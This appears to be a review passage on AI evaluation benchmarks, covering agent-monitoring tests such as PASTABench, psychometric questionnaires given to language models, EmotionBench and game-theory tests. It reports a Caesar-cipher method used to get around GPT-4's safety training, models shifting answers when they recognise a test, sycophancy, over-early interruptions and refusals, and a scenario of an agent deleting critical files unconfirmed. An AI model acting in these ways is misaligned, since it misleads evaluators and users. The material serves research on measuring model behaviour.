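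PaSBench has no safe scenarios, so it cannot measure false alarms. *PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, includes 259 videos without a risk among its 740. Models did reasonably well on videos of daily life but raised alarms indiscriminately on driving videos, where routine and dangerous scenes look alike. The wording of the question also affects how often models report a hazard. In *From Sports to Safety*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed models sports clips in which no accident happened. GPT-5 reported a hazard in 28% of these clips when asked to describe the situation and in 59% when asked whether there was any danger.

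With AI agents, the hard part is deciding when to interrupt. In *PASTABench*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 16 models monitor 1,139 simulated agent tasks and decide after each step whether to interrupt. The right time is between the first sign of danger and the step that would cause irreversible harm. In one task, the first sign is a label marking some files as critical, and the harmful step is the agent's command to delete them without confirmation.

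The best model, GPT-4o, interrupted the agent at the right time and named the specific risk in 40.74% of tasks. It interrupted too early in 31.08% and too late in 0.70%. In the rest, it either named the wrong risk or did not interrupt. On average, the 16 models interrupted too early in 46.61% of tasks, which would make them tiresome to work with. The newest of them was Gemini 3 Pro, so current models may do better.

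Sun and colleagues suspected that many models were reacting to alarming words, so they replaced terms such as "knife" and "steam" with neutral ones and ran the tasks again. Both Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model QwQ-32B had originally interrupted early in more than 60% of tasks. After the change, 115 of Gemini's early interruptions moved into the right window, compared with only 27 of QwQ-32B's. They take this as evidence that open models depend more heavily on hazard words. The evidence is indirect because the count leaves out early interruptions that disappeared altogether after the words were replaced.

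## Giving psychological tests to language models

PsychoBench tests how a model describes itself, whereas the safety studies test what a model does when someone makes a request. Huang, Wang and colleagues introduced it in *Who Is ChatGPT?* (October 2023), which became an oral presentation at ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference.

### How PsychoBench works

PsychoBench has thirteen scales in four groups. Three measure personality traits. One of these, the Big Five Inventory, covers openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Another covers the "dark" traits of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people). Four scales deal with relationships and social roles, three with motivation, and three with emotional abilities such as empathy.

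The researchers tested GPT-4, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo), OpenAI's older text-davinci-003 and two sizes of Llama 2. They told each model to reply only with numbers, which simplified scoring and made the models less likely to decline to discuss personal matters. They shuffled the questions and ran every scale ten times.

The Big Five Inventory has nine statements about agreeableness, which the model rates from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Five describe an agreeable person and four a disagreeable one. Suppose a model rates the first group 5, 5, 5, 4 and 5, and the second group 1, 1, 2 and 1. The scorer subtracts each rating in the second group from 6, which gives 5, 5, 4 and 5. The nine ratings then add up to 43, and dividing by nine gives a score of 4.8.

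Those answers are invented, but 4.8 was also GPT-4's real average, compared with 3.6 for people. The human figures come from earlier studies of particular groups, and the paper acknowledges that these groups are not representative. The 3.6 comes from 1,221 young people in three Chinese provinces, while the figures for the dark traits come from 470 psychology students in the southeastern United States.

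These are some of the results, including those of a further experiment in which GPT-4 received the questions in cipher:

| Measure | Range (midpoint) | GPT-4 | GPT-4 in cipher | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 1–5 (3) | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Narcissism | 1–9 (5) | 2.0 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| Machiavellianism | 1–9 (5) | 1.1 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Psychopathy | 1–9 (5) | 1.2 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Empathy | 1–7 (4) | 6.8 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
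| Self-efficacy (belief that one can cope) | 10–40 (25) | 39.9 | 36.9 | 29.6 |
| Optimism | 0–24 (12) | 16.2 | 19.7 | 14.7 |
| Flattering self-description | 0–21 (10.5) | 18.0 | 17.5 | about 7 |

The last row covers a scale designed to catch people who present themselves too favourably. It asks about common failings, such as whether all of one's habits are good. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models' high scores show a "hypocritical" disposition. But a language model has no such habits, so its denial of bad ones might be literally true, even though the same denial would be suspicious from a person.

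### The cipher experiment

The cipher test combines Jiao's two lines of research. The researchers reasoned that safety training discourages models from talking about their feelings, and that CipherChat could bypass it. They therefore gave GPT-4 the questionnaires in a Caesar cipher to get answers that "reflect the true thoughts of GPT-4". They found that the personality scores were closer to those of people.

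GPT-4 may simply have misread many of the encoded questions and answered partly at random, which would have moved its averages towards the middle of each scale. Much of the table fits this explanation. Its psychopathy score rose almost to the midpoint, and its empathy score fell most of the way there. Its scores for interest in eight broad fields of work, which had ranged from 2.9 to 4.1 out of 5, narrowed to between 3.2 and 3.5.

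Misreading may account for some of the results, but it does not account for all of them. Self-efficacy and flattering self-description stayed far above their midpoints, and optimism moved further from its midpoint. A habit of agreeing with everything might keep self-efficacy high, because all its statements point the same way. It can't explain the optimism score, because half of the scored statements are pessimistic and agreeing with all the scored statements would give 12, the midpoint. The paper does not test this interpretation of its scores. Asking GPT-4 factual questions in the same cipher and format would be a useful check.

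The two emotional intelligence scales also gave conflicting results. GPT-4's score on one fell from 151.4 to 121.8 in cipher, while none of the four parts of the other changed significantly. If the cipher had revealed GPT-4's real emotional abilities, its scores on the two scales should have changed together.

A more human-like profile is not necessarily a truer one. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to play an ordinary person, its self-efficacy score fell from 38.5 to 29.6, the human average. Prompting in cipher also changes a model's answers, and the experiment does not show that those answers are more genuine than the usual ones.

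### The dispute over reliability and validity

Jiao was second author of the group's main study of reliability, *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (Huang et al., 2023). The team gave the Big Five Inventory to four models under every combination of five instructions, five wordings of the statements, ten languages, five styles of answer label and two answer orders, for a total of 2,500 versions per model. Only 3% of GPT-3.5's profiles were outliers, nearly all from Arabic or Chinese versions with numbered answers in descending order. Fortnightly tests from September 2023 to January 2024 found no significant change in GPT-3.5's scores, although OpenAI updated the model during that time.

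The authors also point out that GPT-3.5's scores had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.3 to 0.4 points, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 for people. This is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks, because the human figure measures how much people differ from one another, whereas reliability concerns how much one respondent's scores vary from test to test. In PsychoBench, four of the five models scored either 4.1 or 4.2 for openness, so a spread of 0.3 is too wide to tell those four apart on that trait.

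A newer study gives better evidence that the profiles are distinctive. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven questionnaires, five times each in Chinese and in English. Repeated runs of one model were so alike that the researchers could identify the model from its answers. But 13.32% of the items received no valid answer. The share was 37.81% for DeepSeek V3.2 and only 1.94% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Missing answers were common on extraversion and emotional stability and rare on social dominance. Shao and colleagues argue that the questionnaires record how a model responds, but warn against treating the scores as inner psychological states.

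A stable score may still depend on the model recognising the test. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave eight models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes, starting a new conversation for each batch. GPT-4 scored 3.64 for agreeableness when given one question at a time and 4.41 when given 20. Its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Across all five traits, its scores moved towards the socially desirable end by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations, a very large effect. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality test had about the same effect as giving it five questions at once.

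Salecha and colleagues used a different questionnaire from PsychoBench, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Still, answering one question at a time was enough for GPT-4 to give itself a fairly ordinary human score for agreeableness in plain English rather than cipher. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) proposes a different format, with 30 pairs of statements matched as closely as possible for desirability so that neither choice is much more flattering.

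Validity is harder to establish, and Jiao and colleagues tested it in PsychoBench by having GPT-3.5 play a psychopath, a liar, an ordinary person and a hero. Its psychopathy score was 4.0 by default, 7.3 as the psychopath, 5.5 as the liar and 2.6 as the hero. When they then asked it questions that could draw out harmful replies, it gave more unsafe answers as the psychopath and the liar. They concluded that the scales were satisfactorily valid.

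This shows that GPT-3.5 could keep up a role across two tasks. But the instruction to play a psychopath could have produced both the dark scores and the unsafe answers, so the experiment does not show that a model's score predicts its behaviour when it has no assigned role. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, found that even assigned roles can have little effect on behaviour. Telling models to be agreeable strongly raised their agreeableness scores but barely changed how often they gave up an answer after a user disagreed, which was the study's measure of sycophancy. In the main test, on 12 models, only about 24% of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

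One possible defence is that the Big Five is too broad. Even in people, its correlations with specific behaviours rarely exceed 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore compared the Big Five with questions about the exact behaviour they would test, such as how carefully the model intended to turn over cards in a gambling game. They tested 11 models on risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty about confidence, and implicit bias.

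Within one conversation, the specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour on the first three tasks, which is within the human range. The correlation for the Big Five was no more than 0.07. On implicit bias, however, the more strongly a model stated its intention to avoid bias, the more stereotyped its choices were.

The researchers then put the questions and the task in separate conversations. The correlation for honesty fell from 0.67 to 0.53, but for sycophancy it fell from 0.47 to −0.07, and only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation overall. Much of the questions' apparent predictive power had come from the model's earlier answers remaining in the conversation. This result partly supports the use of adapted scales, since a narrow question can be informative for some models and behaviours, but an evaluator would have to check each case.

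Questionnaires written for people may be the problem. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times. The answers formed five highly reliable scales. He then had 151 people rate samples of the models' writing on the same five qualities. The correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the human ratings averaged 0.09. The highest was 0.40, for wordiness, and even that was uncertain with only 25 models. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

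The same gap appears when models give advice. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) turned questionnaire statements into 2,262 realistic dilemmas and asked 25 models what the user should do. Models often endorsed thinking before acting but then recommended the impulsive option. The models had to choose one course of action, so the result may not hold when they can hedge.

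### EmotionBench

EmotionBench measures how a model's reported mood changes when it is told to imagine being in an unpleasant situation. In *Emotionally Numb or Empathetic?*, Huang, Lam and colleagues (2023) had each model rate ten positive and ten negative feelings from 1 to 5, before and after it was given a situation. The ratings for each set of ten add up to a total between 10 and 50. The team collected 428 situations from psychology papers, covering eight emotions including anger, guilt and jealousy. For comparison, 1,266 people did the same exercise with some of the situations.

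| | Positive mood before | Change | Negative mood before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28.0 | −5.1 | 13.6 | +10.4 |
| GPT-4 | 49.8 | −27.6 | 10.0 | +22.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 39.2 | −15.4 | 26.3 | +0.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 41.0 | −7.8 | 22.7 | +7.0 |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 31.9 | −10.8 | 10.0 | +19.3 |

The models' scores mostly moved in the right direction, but often much further than people's did. This was partly because GPT-4 began with almost the highest possible positive mood and the lowest possible negative one. After the situations, its positive mood was 22.2, close to the human 22.9, but its negative mood was 32.2, well above the human 24.0. In one jealousy scenario, though, where an acquaintance buys the same item for much less, people's negative feelings rose while the models' fell.

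The paper also concludes that models cannot connect similar situations, based on a harder test in which GPT-3.5 was asked to imagine a situation and then answer questionnaires that approach the emotion indirectly. After the prompt about an infuriating classmate, for example, it rated statements about sometimes wanting to hit people. Only its depression score changed significantly. This is weak support for a claim about language models in general, because the test covered one model and the human volunteers had completed only the simple mood list. Several of the harder questionnaires also measure lasting tendencies, so people's answers might not change much after briefly imagining a situation either.

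A model's reported mood shows that it can work out which feelings suit a situation, but does not establish that it feels anything, particularly when the prompt tells it to imagine being the protagonist. The situations still clearly changed GPT-3.5's behaviour. When Huang and colleagues asked it to describe various demographic groups, it refused 0% of the time with no situation, 12.5% after positive situations and 29.5% after negative ones. They treated refusals as a sign of toxic content, which is doubtful because a refusal may simply be caution.

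### GAMA-Bench

GAMA-Bench has models play games rather than describe themselves. In *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) had ten copies of a model play each of eight games from game theory. Jiao was a corresponding author, and the paper appeared at ICLR 2025.

In the public goods game, each of ten players has 20 tokens per round and secretly decides how many to put in a shared pot, which is doubled and split equally among all ten. Each player ends up with 40 tokens if everyone contributes everything, and 20 if nobody contributes. But if nine players contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the pot grows from 180 to 360, so the nine end up with 36 each and the free rider ends up with 56. Each token a player contributes returns only 0.2 tokens to that player, so contributing nothing is always best for the individual, although it leaves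 the group worse off.

In this game, the benchmark gives the maximum score of 100 when players contribute nothing. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 100, so its copies never put in a token. A high score therefore indicates self-interested strategy, and someone looking for a cooperative assistant might prefer a low one.

Gemini 1.5 Pro also had the best average over the eight games, 69.8, followed by GPT-4o with 66.7 and Llama 3.1 70B with 65.9. The paper's abstract omits GPT-4o and lists Llama second. All these models date from 2024, so the ranking is of little use for judging current ones.

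The games also give little evidence that a model has one general level of selfishness. GPT-4 Turbo scored 89.2 on the public goods game, meaning it contributed very little. It scored only 0.9 on the diner's dilemma, where players split a restaurant bill equally and the selfish choice is the expensive dish, because it almost always ordered the cheap one. Huang and colleagues attribute both results to risk aversion, which they say led GPT-4 Turbo to keep its money in each game.

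A model's behavior in these games can depend on the prompt as much as its questionnaire answers do. When the researchers added an instruction to think step by step, GPT-3.5's score on the diner's dilemma rose by 78.5 points. The model went from nearly always ordering the cheap dish to usually ordering the expensive one.
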